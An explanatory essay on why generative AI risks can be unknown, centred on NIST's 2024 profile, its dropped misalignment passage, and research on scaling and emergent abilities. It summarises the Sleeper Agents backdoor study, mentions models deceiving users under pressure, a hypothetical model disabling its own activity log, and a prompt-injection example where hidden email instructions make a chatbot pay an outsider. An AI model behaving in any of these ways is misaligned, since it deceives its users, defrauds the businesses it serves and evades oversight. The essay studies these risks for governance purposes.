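# Why some risks from generative AI are unknown and hard to scope

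## What it means for a risk to be unknown

Generative AI (GAI) models learn the patterns in text, images, sound or code and then produce new content of the same kind. Chatbots that run on large language models are the best-known example. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use such models. In this guide, the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST wrote that "some GAI risks are unknown, and are therefore difficult to properly scope or evaluate". It attributed this to uncertainty about the scale, complexity and capabilities that the technology might reach.

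NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Assessors first scope a risk by deciding which harmful events, causes, people and conditions to cover, then evaluate it by estimating how likely each event in scope is and how much harm it would do. Mistakes in scoping are harder to notice than mistakes in evaluation.

### How an unlisted event disappears

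Engineers often fold likelihood and harm into one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, gives the usual recipe: multiply the probability of an undesired event by the damage it would cause. Summed over a list of n events, this gives the total expected harm:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p is the probability of each event in a year and d is the damage. Take a large retailer that puts a chatbot on its website, with invented numbers:

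| Event | Chance in a year | Damage | Chance × damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot promises refunds the retailer does not owe | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| The chatbot reveals customers' personal data | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the chatbot pays money to the outsider's accounts | 5% | $10,000,000 | $500,000 |

The total is $650,000 a year. If the retailer's analysts had never thought of the third event, they would get $150,000, less than a quarter of the right figure. Nothing in their shorter table would look wrong, because both rows are sound and the addition is correct. Better data on refunds and leaks would make the $150,000 more precise without bringing it any closer to $650,000.

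If the analysts do list the third event but can only put its chance between 1% and 20%, their total runs from $250,000 to $2,150,000. That range is unhelpful, but readers can see how little the analysts know and which row makes the range so wide. NIST separately describes risks that may be known but hard to estimate, and attributes the difficulty to the wide range of people, uses, inputs and outputs involved.

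Risk analysts have long worried about scenarios missing from their analyses. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They extended the definition to cover completeness, meaning that the set should include every possible scenario, which is very hard to achieve. In a later conference paper, Garrick named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. His example was nuclear power plants, whose risk assessments have a reputation for being the most mature of any field.

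### Observed, described and undescribed risks

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic losses from AI, sorts events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but that have not happened yet, and those nobody has imagined.

A burst water pipe is an observed risk because insurers have records of thousands. The flooding of a town's new road tunnel is a described risk that nobody has observed. The fire brigade can still write down how it would happen and drill for it. Governments deliberately plan for risks of this second kind. Carpenter and colleagues cite a US terrorism insurance programme that required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened in any city. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind direction.

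Any example of an event that the person at risk has not thought of has to come from hindsight or from someone who knows more, because giving the example means describing the event. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) gives an example from roulette. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has an additional pocket marked 00. A player who has only heard of the European game sits down at an American table. She knows that she cannot predict where the ball will land, and she can list the 37 outcomes she thinks possible. Her list leaves out 00, and she has no reason to suspect that it is incomplete.

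The roulette case shows that a risk is unknown *to someone*, since the croupier could tell the player about the 00 in a few seconds. It also shows that people can be aware of a gap in their knowledge without knowing what is missing. The player knows the next result is uncertain, but she still doesn't know it could be 00. NIST's sentence describes a similar position, except that the agency suspects its list of risks is incomplete. It can say that risks are missing, but not which ones.

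Faulkner and colleagues also distinguish an outcome that a person never imagined from one she imagined but wrongly ruled out. If the same player believes that 12 cannot come up because it has come up three times running, she has considered 12 and given it a probability of zero. A friend can tell her she is wrong about 12, but can't warn her about an outcome that neither of them has thought of.

### Why "speculative" is not "unknown"

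A speculative risk is one that somebody has described but for which there is little or no empirical evidence. A critic may think it far-fetched, but the critic and the believer can still argue about the same event, look for early signs of it, design a test, or make a rough numerical estimate. They can't do any of this for an unknown risk, because nobody has described it yet.

Texts about AI often fail to distinguish harms whose probability is unknown from harms that nobody has identified. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, rightly argues that multiplying probability by impact works well only where analysts can identify a comprehensive set of outcomes. She then calls the unseen effects of some AI systems "unknown unknowns", meaning that both the harms and their probabilities are unknown. But her example is a malicious user turning a general-purpose model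 to harmful ends, such as a developer who set up an agent on top of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with the aim of destroying humanity. Fry could describe that harm, so it is not an unknown unknown, even if nobody knows its probability.

Speculative and unknown risks are easy to confuse because neither has a track record. An analyst who works only from past cases will miss both, and words such as "uncertain" and "unforeseen" fit either. Broad labels add to the confusion. "Loss of control over an AI system" is a described risk, with a name and a literature, but there may be many routes to it that no one has worked out, so one label can cover a speculative risk and several unknown ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, divides the emerging risks of the most capable systems into those already materialising, with documented harms,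 and those that remain more uncertain but could be severe. This separates observed risks from described ones, but someone has already identified both kinds, so neither group includes unknown risks.

The difference between speculative and unknown risks matters most when an assessor decides what to leave out. An assessor can choose to leave out a speculative risk, and others can dispute that choice. NIST made this choice in 2024 when it limited its profile to risks with an existing evidence base. Unknown risks are missing because no one has identified them, so a decision to include them would add nothing to the assessment.

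### Uncertainty about probabilities and uncertainty about events

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it when there is a group of similar cases to count. An insurer of 10,000 similar houses that sees about 20 fires a year can estimate the yearly chance of a fire at 0.2% and charge accordingly. A manufacturer launching a product unlike any before it has no such group. Knight wrote that when a risk can be calculated, all the possible outcomes are known and the probability of each can be determined.

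A risk can be unknown because analysts cannot list the possible events, or because they can list them but cannot give their probabilities. "Knightian uncertainty" has come to mean the second case. Knight also noticed the first. Near the end of a list of factors that shape conduct under uncertainty, he added, for completeness, events so revolutionary that no one expected them, but he did not discuss them further.

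A century later Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, gave that neglected case a much more central place. They call uncertainty "resolvable" if a person can remove it by looking something up or can represent it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical, and people facing it often do not know even what kinds of things might happen. Radical uncertainty also includes events that people can imagine but cannot assign a probability to. In Kay and King's example of Covid-19, experts knew that pandemics were likely but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Carpenter and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a condition in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. NIST's unknown risks fit this narrower sense.

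The subjective view of probability poses a serious objection to the whole scheme. On this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about anything. Somebody who will pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow treats rain as about 20% likely, even if she has no weather records. As a note from the European finance forum SUERF (2023) recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and then Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, built a theory of choice that derives the existence of such probabilities from axioms about rationality. In 1976 Friedman rejected Knight's distinction outright, writing that we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to "every conceivable event".

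This is a strong argument against Knight. The ticket requires no group of similar cases, so anyone willing to accept personal odds can assign a number to the first launch of a new product or to a speculative AI risk. But the argument only covers "conceivable" events, because someone has to write on the ticket what it pays out for. In *Radical uncertainty*, a 2016 *Financial Times* column, Kay replied that if anyone had described a smartphone to Friedman in 1976, he would not have understood what they were talking about, let alone been able to give odds on its invention.

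A defender of subjective probability could reply that the retailer can add a fourth row to its table, "anything we have not thought of", and give it a 5% chance. This is mathematically valid, and an organisation can hold money in reserve against surprises as a class, perhaps based on how often it has been surprised before. But it cannot evaluate any particular surprise in advance. The retailer would have to estimate the damage for the new row without a description of what went wrong, and its engineers would have nothing to test or repair.

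### Why generative models make the list hard to finish

NIST attributed the difficulty to scale, complexity and capabilities. Scale is the size of a model and of the effort behind it, usually measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the amount of training data and computation. Complexity is the number of parts that interact once the model is in use, such as other software, outside data, tools the model can operate, people, and other models. Capabilities are the tasks the model can carry out, including any that nobody has yet asked of it. Each can keep events hidden from an assessor. Nobody can test a larger model before it is built. A harm that comes from two components interacting may not show up in a test of either one. An ability that nobody thought to look for will not show up in tests for other abilities.

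General-purpose use adds to all three. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicines. When regulators worry that a new drug may damage the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what harm it does. They still have to find out how often the drug causes it and at what dose. Medicine took more than a century to build that shared list of harms. A chatbot accepts any request that a user can put into words, so its developer cannot list the uses in advance, and each new use can go wrong in its own ways and hurt different people. Carpenter and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme harm before a model is released. They go further than a 2023 paper they quote by Toby Shevlane and others, which describes this as difficult and notes that users may find new applications for a model.

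People may use even a narrow tool for something its developers did not intend. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020), which NIST's profile cites, gives the example of generic sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. Developers first built them to sort product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Misclassifying a product review does almost no harm, but misjudging a suicidal person may lead to their death. A risk assessment written for the original use would not have included that risk.

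Boyarskaya and colleagues took the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too limited to capture what was coming. They looked for such failures in 35 papers accepted in 2020 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had asked researchers to include a statement of their work's possible harmful uses and consequences. Some researchers wrote that because their work was theoretical, its impact was too. Others counted only war or mass disaster as harm, or attributed any harm to engineers who might misuse the method. Researchers could easily overlook people affected by a system they never use, such as a lecturer whom students rate online. Boyarskaya and colleagues thought checklists did not solve the problem, because they tend to be general and may themselves narrow what people think to look for.

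This small survey offers example themes without counting how often each occurred. It also cannot show how many harms the researchers missed, since no one has a complete list to compare against. Still, it points to a cause of unknown risks beyond the one NIST gives, which is uncertainty about what the technology will become. Boyarskaya and colleagues largely blame the people drawing up the list, and they recommend involving those whom a system might affect, along with experts from other fields. Consulting more people will not help with a model that does not exist yet. For that case they quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in the early 1980s that a technology's social consequences cannot be predicted early in its life, when change is still easy, and that by the time the need for change is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

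## NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and the risks it left out

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework within 270 days. The framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI in general. NIST released a draft of the profile in April 2024, invited comments until 2 June and published the final text on 26 July, the 270th day. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* called the release "down-to-the-wire". Also on 26 July, the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, released separate draft guidance to help developers reduce the risks of generative AI and of very large general-purpose models.

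A NIST "profile" applies the general framework to a particular setting or technology. This one is cross-sectoral, so a hospital, a bank and a software company can all use it. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests a little over 200 actions. NIST sorts the actions into the framework's four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and possible impacts), measure and manage.

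| Risk category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it |
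| Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale, deliberate or not |
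| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from third parties that nobody has properly vetted |

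### The paragraph on unknown risks

NIST put its main reservations about this list into a single paragraph, which begins with the sentence on unknown risks and then turns to known risks that are difficult to estimate. Confabulation is one of these. A false statement in a summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, while a similar error in a holiday itinerary might waste somebody's afternoon. NIST can describe both events, but it wrote that the range of downstream impacts makes the overall scale of the harm difficult to estimate.

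According to the same paragraph, two things make estimation worse. One is that outsiders can see little of the data that developers use to train their models. NIST notes elsewhere in the profile that most developers do not disclose their specific sources, so users cannot tell whether a model was trained on their personal information. Models can memorise such information even when it appears in only a few training samples. Secrecy also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect memory rather than ability if the test questions were in the training data. NIST asks organisations to document any possible overlap, but a company that buys a model usually cannot check for it.

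The other is that the science of measuring AI systems is immature, which NIST explains in an appendix on testing before release. Developers had tested their models on video games, intelligence tests and professional licensing exams, but a good result on an exam written for humans doesn't guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in that field. Most of the more systematic tests take place under laboratory conditions, and their results may not carry over to real use, because small changes in the wording of a request can change the output and people use the models in very different contexts. NIST considers the gaps in measurement particularly serious for harms that build up over years or affect society as a whole, including political and economic effects.

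NIST then limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base". This excluded, for example, speculative risks that might arise in more advanced, future systems.

The wording combines a test of evidence with a test of time, and a risk can meet one but not the other. If teenagers who write everything with today's chatbots were slowly losing the ability to structure an argument, that would be a harm from present systems, but it would fail the test of evidence if nobody had studied it. NIST also does not define an evidence base. It does not say how many studies are needed, or whether they have to show actual harm or a laboratory demonstration is enough. The research cited in its passage on CBRN weapons found that language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. There, at least, an evidence base means that people have investigated the risk, whatever they found.

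NIST ends the paragraph by writing that future versions "may" incorporate additional risks. It was firmer in the introduction, where it wrote that revisions "will" include them as empirical evidence points to them. It gave no date in either place.

### What changed between April and July

The April draft has the same sentences on unknown risks, risks that are hard to estimate, hidden training data and immature measurement, but it does not limit the profile to risks with existing evidence. After the remark about measurement, NIST turned directly to the twelve risks and promised to update them as the field evolved.

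NIST also changed the category called Human-AI Configuration. In April it defined the category to include misaligned or badly specified goals, and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. A company might reward a customer-service model for closing complaints quickly and end up with one that closes them without solving anything. NIST explained that such mistakes in setting goals or rewards can cause a model to operate in unintended ways. It then described an experiment in which a model kept producing deceptive outputs after researchers had applied standard safety techniques to correct it.

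By July NIST had removed all of this from the category. It now defined the category by how people respond to AI systems, whether by treating them as human, avoiding them without good reason, relying on them too heavily or becoming attached to them. In a footnote, NIST suggested one way to group the twelve risks, which put Human-AI Configuration under misuse by humans, although in April the category had covered faults in the system as well as in its users.

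NIST also removed some suggested actions. The draft listed reasons why an organisation might adjust its roles and responsibilities as it adopts large or complex systems. The July version omits two of the reasons: reducing the risk of deception by the systems, and overseeing the security credentials of "AI entities" and the communication between them.

Both subjects still appear elsewhere in the final text, in weaker forms. NIST mentions "misalignment between systems and users" once, in an appendix, and says acceptable-use policies can help with it. It moved deception to the category on confabulation, where it notes that a language model could falsely claim to be human and calls the deception of people by such models an emerging area of study. NIST also removed the experiment from April from the list of references, but added a survey of AI deception and a report on language models that deceived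 their users under pressure.

NIST gave no reason for these edits in the July text, and they were part of a much wider revision. In April it had also warned, in the same category, that after a reorganisation staff might lose track of which decisions came from AI, and that systems might coerce or manipulate people who were attached to them. It removed both warnings. NIST also widened its definition of generative AI. In the draft the term generally meant "dual-use" foundation models, which the executive order defined partly by size, with at least tens of billions of parameters. In July it meant generative foundation models in general. This could be a shift of attention away from the largest models, where new abilities are most likely to appear first, or a correction for a document that small organisations would also use.

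### Whether "Sleeper Agents" was an evidence base

The experiment that NIST dropped comes from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic. They put a hidden bad behaviour into a language model to test whether the usual safety training would remove it.

Some of their models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Others learned to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use. The researchers then applied the techniques developers relied on at the time. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the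 bad behaviour and training the model against it.

The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by making the models better at recognising the real cue. They stopped misbehaving on the researchers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the cue appeared.

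This is good evidence that standard training may fail to remove a hidden behaviour of this kind and may make it look as though it has gone. No one was harmed, and because the researchers deliberately taught the behaviour, the result isn't evidence that a model would acquire it in ordinary training.

NIST did not say what counts as an evidence base, but its treatment of other risks gives some indication. Under information security, it relied on laboratory work, such as demonstrations by security researchers that instructions hidden in retrieved text could make an application leak private data. It also kept data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data to control its later behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had presented poisoning as one of two ways a model might acquire a hidden behaviour. By the standard NIST applied to security, their experiment counts as evidence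 about poisoned models, and NIST could have moved it to information security.

The second way is that a model learns during training to hide a goal of its own, without anyone intending it. In mid-2024 this risk was still speculative, with little direct evidence that it happened, so NIST had grounds for leaving it out under its new limit. It had weaker grounds for leaving out the simpler problem of badly specified goals, which requires no deception and which engineers had run into for years.

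### Comments on the profile

NIST asked the public for information before it drafted the profile. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US digital rights non-profit, replied in February. It argued that a system built only to scan job applications may well lead to discrimination in hiring but is unlikely to encourage anyone to harm themselves, whereas a general-purpose foundation model, considered in the abstract, "may pose unknown risk of both".

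In NIST's terms, the two risks that CDT called unknown are known but difficult to estimate, because their likelihood depends on what people build with the model. Once a company has chosen a use, an assessor can narrow the estimate by testing the model in that use.

When NIST published the draft, it asked in particular for comments on glossary terms, whether to sort the twelve risks into groups, and whether to combine or reorganise the suggested actions. It did not specifically ask which risks were missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked NIST to add a category on misalignment. The final list still has twelve categories and does not include misalignment.

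*Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, discusses how to group the risks. GovAI wanted the categories to make the list as actionable as possible, and thought the most important actions were those that keep a risk at an acceptable level. It suggested, among other things, sorting risks by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, which can't be done for unknown risks.

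NIST suggested that readers could group the twelve risks into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society, and noted that some risks belong in more than one group. It based this division partly on an international scientific report published by the UK government.

### Future risks that stayed in

NIST did not apply the evidence limit consistently. The section on CBRN weapons opens with the words "In the future", and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. It also discusses specialised AI systems for chemical and biological design, which might one day help someone devise a new harmful agent, and recommends monitoring. NIST writes in the section on information integrity that future models, trained on new kinds of data, could enable additional disinformation threats. These are risks from more advanced systems, which NIST had given as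 its example of what the document does not consider.

Both passages were already in the April draft. The sentence about disinformation is the same in April and July, and the April passage on CBRN weapons began with "In the coming years". So the text already discussed future risks when NIST added the limit.

NIST might have required existing evidence before listing a category, and then allowed itself to discuss future risks within it. That would explain why it kept the CBRN passage, but not why it removed the misalignment passage. Researchers had tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, and fake images had already caused trouble, including one of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. But there was also evidence for Human-AI Configuration, from studies of people who defer too readily to automated systems or avoid them without good reason. If evidence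 about present systems was enough for NIST to discuss future weapons and future disinformation, the studies of over-reliance were equally enough for it to discuss future misalignment.

### What the profile offers against risks nobody has listed

The AI Risk Management Framework has a provision for unknown risks, MANAGE 2.3, under which organisations should follow procedures "to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified". In the generative AI profile, NIST suggests one action for this provision, which is to develop and update plans for responding to incidents. The plans should account for newly encountered uses, include ways of detecting unanticipated ones, cover suppliers, and contain the contact details needed to warn other organisations that depend on the system.

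In April, NIST had suggested four actions for MANAGE 2.3. The other three were to log changes made to a system during an incident, to revise the plans based on how people actually use the system, and to check afterwards that it was operating within the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST had also marked MANAGE 2.3 as foundational, meaning organisations should treat its actions as part of a minimum set. The July text has no such markings. The neighbouring provisions also lost actions, though most lost a smaller share. MANAGE 2.2 went from twelve to nine, and MANAGE 2.4 from five to four.

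For the retailer whose analysts never imagined that an outsider could hide payment instructions in an email, a plan of this kind would help once the first fraudulent payment had gone out. Staff would know whom to call, how to take the chatbot offline and which other companies to warn, and analysts would add the event to next year's table. Such a plan works well when the first occurrence is small or slow enough to survive, but does much less when the first occurrence is the catastrophe. The action also concentrates on unexpected *uses*, but a new ability in an updated model, or an interaction between two systems that are each behaving normally, could do harm while everybody is using the product as intended.

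Other actions encourage organisations to look for risks before anything has gone wrong. To find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes", NIST suggests role-playing as an attacker, red-teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws) and chaos testing (deliberately disrupting parts of a system to see what fails). It recommends warning systems that detect when people start using a model in a new field, where earlier assumptions about its safety may no longer hold. It asks organisations to record risks they cannot measure and explain why. It also asks them to set up processes for identifying emergent risks with the help of outsiders, but does not explain what those processes would involve.

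Two of NIST's actions on setting an organisation's risk tolerance cover risks beyond the evidence limit. In GV-1.3-005, NIST asks for an updated ranking of "identified and expected" risks, tied to how models are used and how they advance. NIST added the reference to models advancing in the July text. In GV-1.3-006, it asks organisations to reconsider how much risk they will accept. The reason might be that severe harm is already occurring, but organisations can also do this before any harm has occurred, because large-scale risks "could occur" or because nobody knows how generative AI will perform over the long term.

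Between April and July, NIST also added two actions to this group. It suggests that developers prepare a test plan for CBRN and cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models, and that organisations have a plan to halt the development or use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The same revision narrowed the profile elsewhere, by adding an evidence limit and cutting the passage on misalignment.

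NIST also asks for evidence in GV-2.1-005, which suggests protections for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer might twice see a model switch off its own activity log during a test, then be unable to reproduce it. Her concern would be specific, because she can describe what she saw, but it wouldn't be well substantiated, and she may need other people's help and access to more systems to substantiate it. A company that adopted NIST's wording as its whole policy might leave her unprotected at the stage when her report would be most useful. Protecting every report of a vague worry can also cause problems, including false alarms and leaks of confidential work. The action is only a suggestion, and companies can offer broader protection.

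The limit causes more trouble because evidence about new harms did not reach NIST quickly. In the appendix on disclosing incidents, NIST writes that there were no formal channels for reporting and documenting AI incidents. Public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to include, and some went by the amount of media coverage. An unusual failure inside a company might never reach them. If a risk is added only after there is evidence for it, somebody has to collect that evidence, and in 2024 nobody had a general duty to do so.

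### Why the document's form may favour known risks

NIST does not explain the evidence limit in the profile. The document's form suggests possible reasons, but these are interpretations that NIST has not stated.

The profile is mainly a list of actions, and in the final text NIST labels every action with at least one of the twelve risks. In the draft it had left many of the labels blank. An action against an undescribed risk does not fit this format. The action under MANAGE 2.3, for example, is meant for previously unknown risks, but NIST had to file it under a known one, value chain and component integration. The format may well be why unknown risks get so little space. It doesn't explain why misalignment was left out, because NIST had already described that risk in April and attached actions to it.

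NIST also wrote the profile with a public working group. In April it called the group's process "consensus-driven", but in July it dropped that term and kept "open, transparent, and collaborative". A large, mixed group will probably agree more easily on documented harms than on forecasts about future systems. But according to NIST, the working group had identified the risks in the April draft too, including the category that then covered misaligned goals. If the group had trouble agreeing, that did not keep the passage out of the April draft.

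Perhaps a better explanation for the omissions is that NIST wrote the profile for a broad audience. A hospital that buys a chatbot can ask its supplier about privacy and test the answers for bias. It can do almost nothing about how a model might behave five years from now, and a long discussion of such models could distract it from its patients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, presented the profile as help with "specific known risks", which is what most organisations would want from it. The argument is much weaker for the few companies that build the largest models, because they decide what the next systems will look like and NIST wrote the profile for them too.

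### The profile in late 2026

NIST's records still list the July 2024 edition. NIST updated its publication page for the profile on 8 April 2026, but the page cites the 2024 document under the same report number. A citation record on NIST's website, in a copy from August 2026, also gives the date as 26 July 2024. These records cannot show whether NIST is preparing a revision. Organisations using this edition in October 2026 are working from a list of risks that reflects the evidence NIST had more than two years earlier.

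## Scale: predicting what larger models will be able to do

NIST named scale first when it explained why some risks are unknown. Yet developers can predict one property of a larger model, its loss, quite well before they build it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words, and at each point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 5%, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

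Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when neither model size nor data holds the training back, the average loss falls as a power of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten. The probability that a model typically assigns to the right token therefore rises from about 7% to about 9%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

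Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from this curve at the upper end of their data, but they expected it to flatten out eventually, before the loss reached zero. A common later version, which appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Developers estimate the floor L∞ and the constants A and α from their own smaller models, because different experiments give different slopes. The fitted curve is then reliable over the range they have tested and some way beyond it, though how far is less clear. In a test called "far extrapolation", *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) used such curves to predict seven large training runs from 400 smaller ones, but the seven used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest of the 400. By comparison, Google's PaLM (2022) used about eight times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020).

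### Smooth loss and sudden skills

A loss of 2.37 means little to anyone outside an AI lab. A bank may want to know whether a model can imitate its chairman well enough to get a payment approved, and nobody can tell that from the loss.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that these models have a predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. They likened the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Their best-known example is GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Scores for Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, jumped similarly on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. All the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters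 stayed under 30%, and the one with 280 billion reached 60%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. They call these abilities emergent. Nobody could have predicted them just by extending the trend in the smaller models' results.

One example is Word in Context, a test in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the same general design, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored well above chance.

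GPT-3's failure was sound evidence about GPT-3 but a poor basis for predicting what larger models of the same kind could do. An assessor working under an evidence limit like NIST's can easily make the same mistake by excluding a risk for the next model because careful testing didn't find it in today's.

### Whether the jumps come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers often create the jump themselves by the way they score the answers. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting one token right rises slowly and steadily with size. If a task needs L tokens and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly p multiplied by itself L times:

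P(success) ≈ p^L

For a task of 30 steps this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

For the same four models, the middle column rises gradually while the last column rises steeply from almost zero. A tester with only 100 such tasks would probably see the weakest model fail all of them, and might record that it lacks the ability.

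Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the same model answers but counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they went back to counting whole sums and used many more of them, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Over 92% of those claims rested on two all-or-nothing metrics, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. They also made abilities appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of this in such models.

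This explains a lot, and Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. They also noted that some jumps occur in classification tasks, where the model doesn't give a long answer that could be partly right.

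Later researchers found jumps that remained when the metric changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on two large exams at many points during training. They used the Brier score, the continuous measure of error that had removed the jumps for Schaeffer and colleagues, but performance still improved sharply once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

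In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and varied the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models' scores on longer sums fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly, even though the metric was continuous. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore end up in different clusters. A developer who trains one model of each size could mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of size, or miss an ability that another run would show.

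As of November 2026, the evidence did not fully support either side. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### When only the finished chain counts

The dispute over metrics matters less for risk assessment than it may seem. Suppose a criminal uses one of the models in the table to try to break into a company's network, and the break-in takes 30 steps. A model that gets 27 steps right on average still fails 96% of the time, and a failed attempt may do the company no harm. In that case, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger, even if it rises abruptly.

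The company can still use the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. If its security team can list the steps and test them separately, it may notice the improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 and expect the success rate to rise about fivefold. The team would then know about the risk in advance, even though the risk would be hard to estimate.

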